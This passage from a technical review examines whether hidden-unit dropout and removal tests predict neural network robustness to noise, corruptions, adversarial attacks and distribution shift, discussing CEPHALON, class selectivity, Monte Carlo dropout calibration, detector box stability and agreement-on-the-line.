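At −2.5 dB, the noise has about 1.8 times the power of the signal. CEPHALON and the two convolutional networks were almost equally good with half of their sensors missing, but with this much noise the convolutional networks were close to guessing and CEPHALON was not. The four detectors' ranking with seven sensors lost is the reverse of their ranking at −2.5 dB. With only four detectors, a complete reversal has a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random, and Kurosawa warns that the test with one remaining sensor is nearly meaningless for every model. Even so, the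 sensor-loss results would not have shown which detector was best for noisy data.

Kurosawa attributes CEPHALON's tolerance of noise mainly to its training. Without sensor dropout in training, its AUC at −5 dB fell from 0.899 to 0.603. When the fully trained network ran with only one parallel block and one output block, its AUC was still 0.853.

The first comparison is good evidence that sensor dropout helped CEPHALON a great deal, but it doesn't show that sensor dropout is enough, because the convolutional networks were trained with it too and scored 0.512 and 0.502. CEPHALON did better than both even without it. Changing the design while holding the training constant changes the AUC by almost 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 from changing the training. Kurosawa acknowledges in the discussion that the training seems to interact with CEPHALON's more expressive design, but the abstract and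 conclusion emphasize the training.

Differences in training complicate the comparison between designs. CEPHALON learned with random subsets of its internal blocks switched off, and with an extra objective that discouraged it from relying on differences between the three sources of data. Switching off blocks after training does not undo the effects of either. A fairer test would give the convolutional networks a similar form of internal dropout, or train CEPHALON without it.

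Losing a sensor removes part of the input, so these results don't show how tolerance of missing hidden units relates to tolerance of noise. In a more relevant test, Kurosawa also removed internal blocks from the two versions of CEPHALON, trained with and without sensor dropout, and tested them on clean data. Both versions kept an AUC of at least 0.997, yet they differed by 0.3 under heavy noise. So two networks of the same design can look equally robust to internal damage but cope very differently with altered data. However, this is only one pair of networks, on a task so easy that removing blocks may not have revealed a real difference between them.

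### Selectivity, corruptions and attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed the class selectivity of hidden units, meaning how strongly they favour one class, and measured robustness to altered images. They controlled selectivity by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

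A negative α penalises selective units, so the network spreads information about each class over more units. A positive α has the opposite effect.

In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs from 200 classes, α = −2 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. Part of the gain may come from better accuracy in general. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier version of the work, also divided corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, and this ratio still improved for 12 of the 15 types.

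Lower selectivity had the opposite effect under adversarial attack, making networks more vulnerable, while networks with high selectivity were less vulnerable. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range, or about 6%, in whichever direction did the most harm. Training on attacked images also raised selectivity, while training with AugMix lowered it, so selectivity and robustness seem to affect each other. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers chose because a classifier mislabeled them.

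Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation based on how units respond to small changes in the input. In low-selectivity networks, these responses are more consistent from image to image, so an attacker can push many units in a harmful direction at once. A random corruption rarely does this, and spreading the information over many units dilutes its effect.

These results are only indirect evidence about removal tests, because the researchers changed how the units developed in training and then altered the images, but did not measure how well the networks tolerated missing units. In earlier removal experiments, selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered, so a network with less selective units may not have a flatter removal curve. If it did, a flat curve would go with better resistance to corruption and worse resistance to attack, and a single robustness score would hide the difference.

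### Disagreement between dropout masks

Monte Carlo dropout is another possible link between hidden units and shifted data. If a network's answers vary more between dropout masks on unfamiliar inputs, that variation might signal a drop in accuracy without labels for the new data.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large test of uncertainty estimates under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied 80 distortions (16 types at five strengths) to the images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each method, they measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. For example, if a network is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 60 right, its calibration error on them is 30 percentage points.

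Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best under strong distortion. Dropout tended to do better than temperature scaling, a method that adjusts a network's confidence using ordinary labelled data. Good calibration on ordinary data did not guarantee good calibration on distorted data. In a separate test with digit classifiers, most methods gave confident answers to images from a different dataset.

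Calibration and disagreement between masks are different measures. If every mask gives an answer a probability of 0.6, and such answers are right 60% of the time, the network is perfectly calibrated even though its masks never disagree. The results of Ovadia and colleagues therefore support dropout as a moderately useful way to estimate confidence, but do not show whether disagreement predicts accuracy.

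Later work has not made dropout's uncertainty estimates dependable. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still describes them as less well calibrated than those of ensembles and heavily dependent on the dropout rate. What the estimates measure also depends on where dropout is applied. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) applies dropout only before the final layer and measures disagreement across 20 masks. The earlier layers produce the same features for every mask, so the disagreement cannot show how those layers would respond to damage.

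*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a digit classifier whose uncertainty, computed from 100 dropout masks, rose on shifted data:

| Test images | Accuracy | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 99.25% | 0.33 |
| Noisy digits | 9.74% | 0.53 |
| Clothing | 6.78% | 19.19 |

The classifier's uncertainty rose as its accuracy fell, but the size of the rise was a poor measure of how much accuracy had been lost. On noisy digits the classifier did no better than guessing among ten classes, yet its uncertainty was only slightly higher than on ordinary digits. Its uncertainty on clothing was 36 times higher than on noisy digits, although accuracy was low in both cases. The accuracy on clothing means little, since no digit is the correct answer for a picture of a shirt. An alarm threshold suitable for clothing would have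 missed all the noisy digits.

### Predicting a detector's accuracy from dropout

The most direct evidence that hidden damage can forecast accuracy on real shifted data comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The method has four steps:

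1. Run the detector normally on a set of images and record the boxes.
2. Run it again with dropout on individual values in some of the hidden feature maps.
3. Match the boxes from the two runs and measure how much each pair overlaps.
4. Average over all the images to get a stability score, which requires no labels.

For one detector, Yang and colleagues computed this score on hundreds of image sets made by altering real street and traffic datasets. The score explained over 94% of the variance in accuracy between sets. They then fitted a line relating the score to accuracy on sets made from nine of ten vehicle datasets, and used it to estimate the detector's accuracy on the original images of the tenth. The estimates were off by 2.25 points on average, compared with 4.46 for the best alternative, which used the detector's confidence.

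A simple baseline that estimates accuracy on the tenth dataset as the average accuracy on the other nine would have an average error of about 5 points. The stability score has less than half that error, while most of the alternatives were no better than the baseline.

The advantage was smaller for pedestrians, where the average error was 3.29 points, against 3.42 for the best alternative. For one version of the detector that used a transformer in place of the convolutional layers, the error was 4.69 points, worse than the confidence method's 3.44. The researchers tuned the dropout rate and its position in the network to maximize the correlation on the training sets. The score was only weakly related to accuracy on individual images, and the researchers expect it to fail when a detector misses most objects, because there are then few boxes to compare.

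This study shows where one detector is likely to do badly, but not which of several detectors is most robust. For example, detector A's boxes might overlap by 0.9 on an easy dataset and 0.8 on a hard one, while detector B's overlap by 0.8 and 0.7. If both have an accuracy of 40 on the easy dataset and 30 on the hard one, stability tracks accuracy perfectly within each detector. But A looks more robust than B, even though they are equally accurate on both datasets.

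### Agreement between separately trained networks

Comparing different networks has produced better forecasts across models than comparing different masks on one network. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which also requires no labels. On many shifts, ordinary and shifted accuracy lie close to a straight line across models once the scale is transformed. When this happens, they found, ordinary and shifted agreement lie close to nearly the same line. One can therefore fit the line using agreement and use it to predict a model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy.

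For the satellite images in WILDS, where the shifted test set comes from later years, the line fitted to agreement was

z₂ = 0.954 z₁ − 0.121

where z₁ and z₂ are the ordinary and shifted values on a normal-distribution scale. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 60% has z₁ = 0.253, so z₂ is 0.121, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%. Where the pattern held, the method's average error was 2 points or less.

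This relationship does not hold everywhere. On cancer tissue from a new hospital, ordinary accuracy explained only 26% of the variance in shifted accuracy, and the linear fit for agreement was equally weak. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which extends the method to large pretrained models, lists the same tissue dataset as an exception. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement is higher than accuracy when the training data contains a misleading cue. One would expect this if networks that learned the same cue make the same mistakes. Masked versions of a single network share their weights, so they may be even more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

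Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for hidden units, which would measure removal curves for many models and check whether they predict accuracy under natural shift better than ordinary accuracy does. The tissue dataset would suit this test because ordinary accuracy leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. On ImageNetV2, a removal curve could hardly improve on ordinary accuracy, even if it measured a real property of the models.
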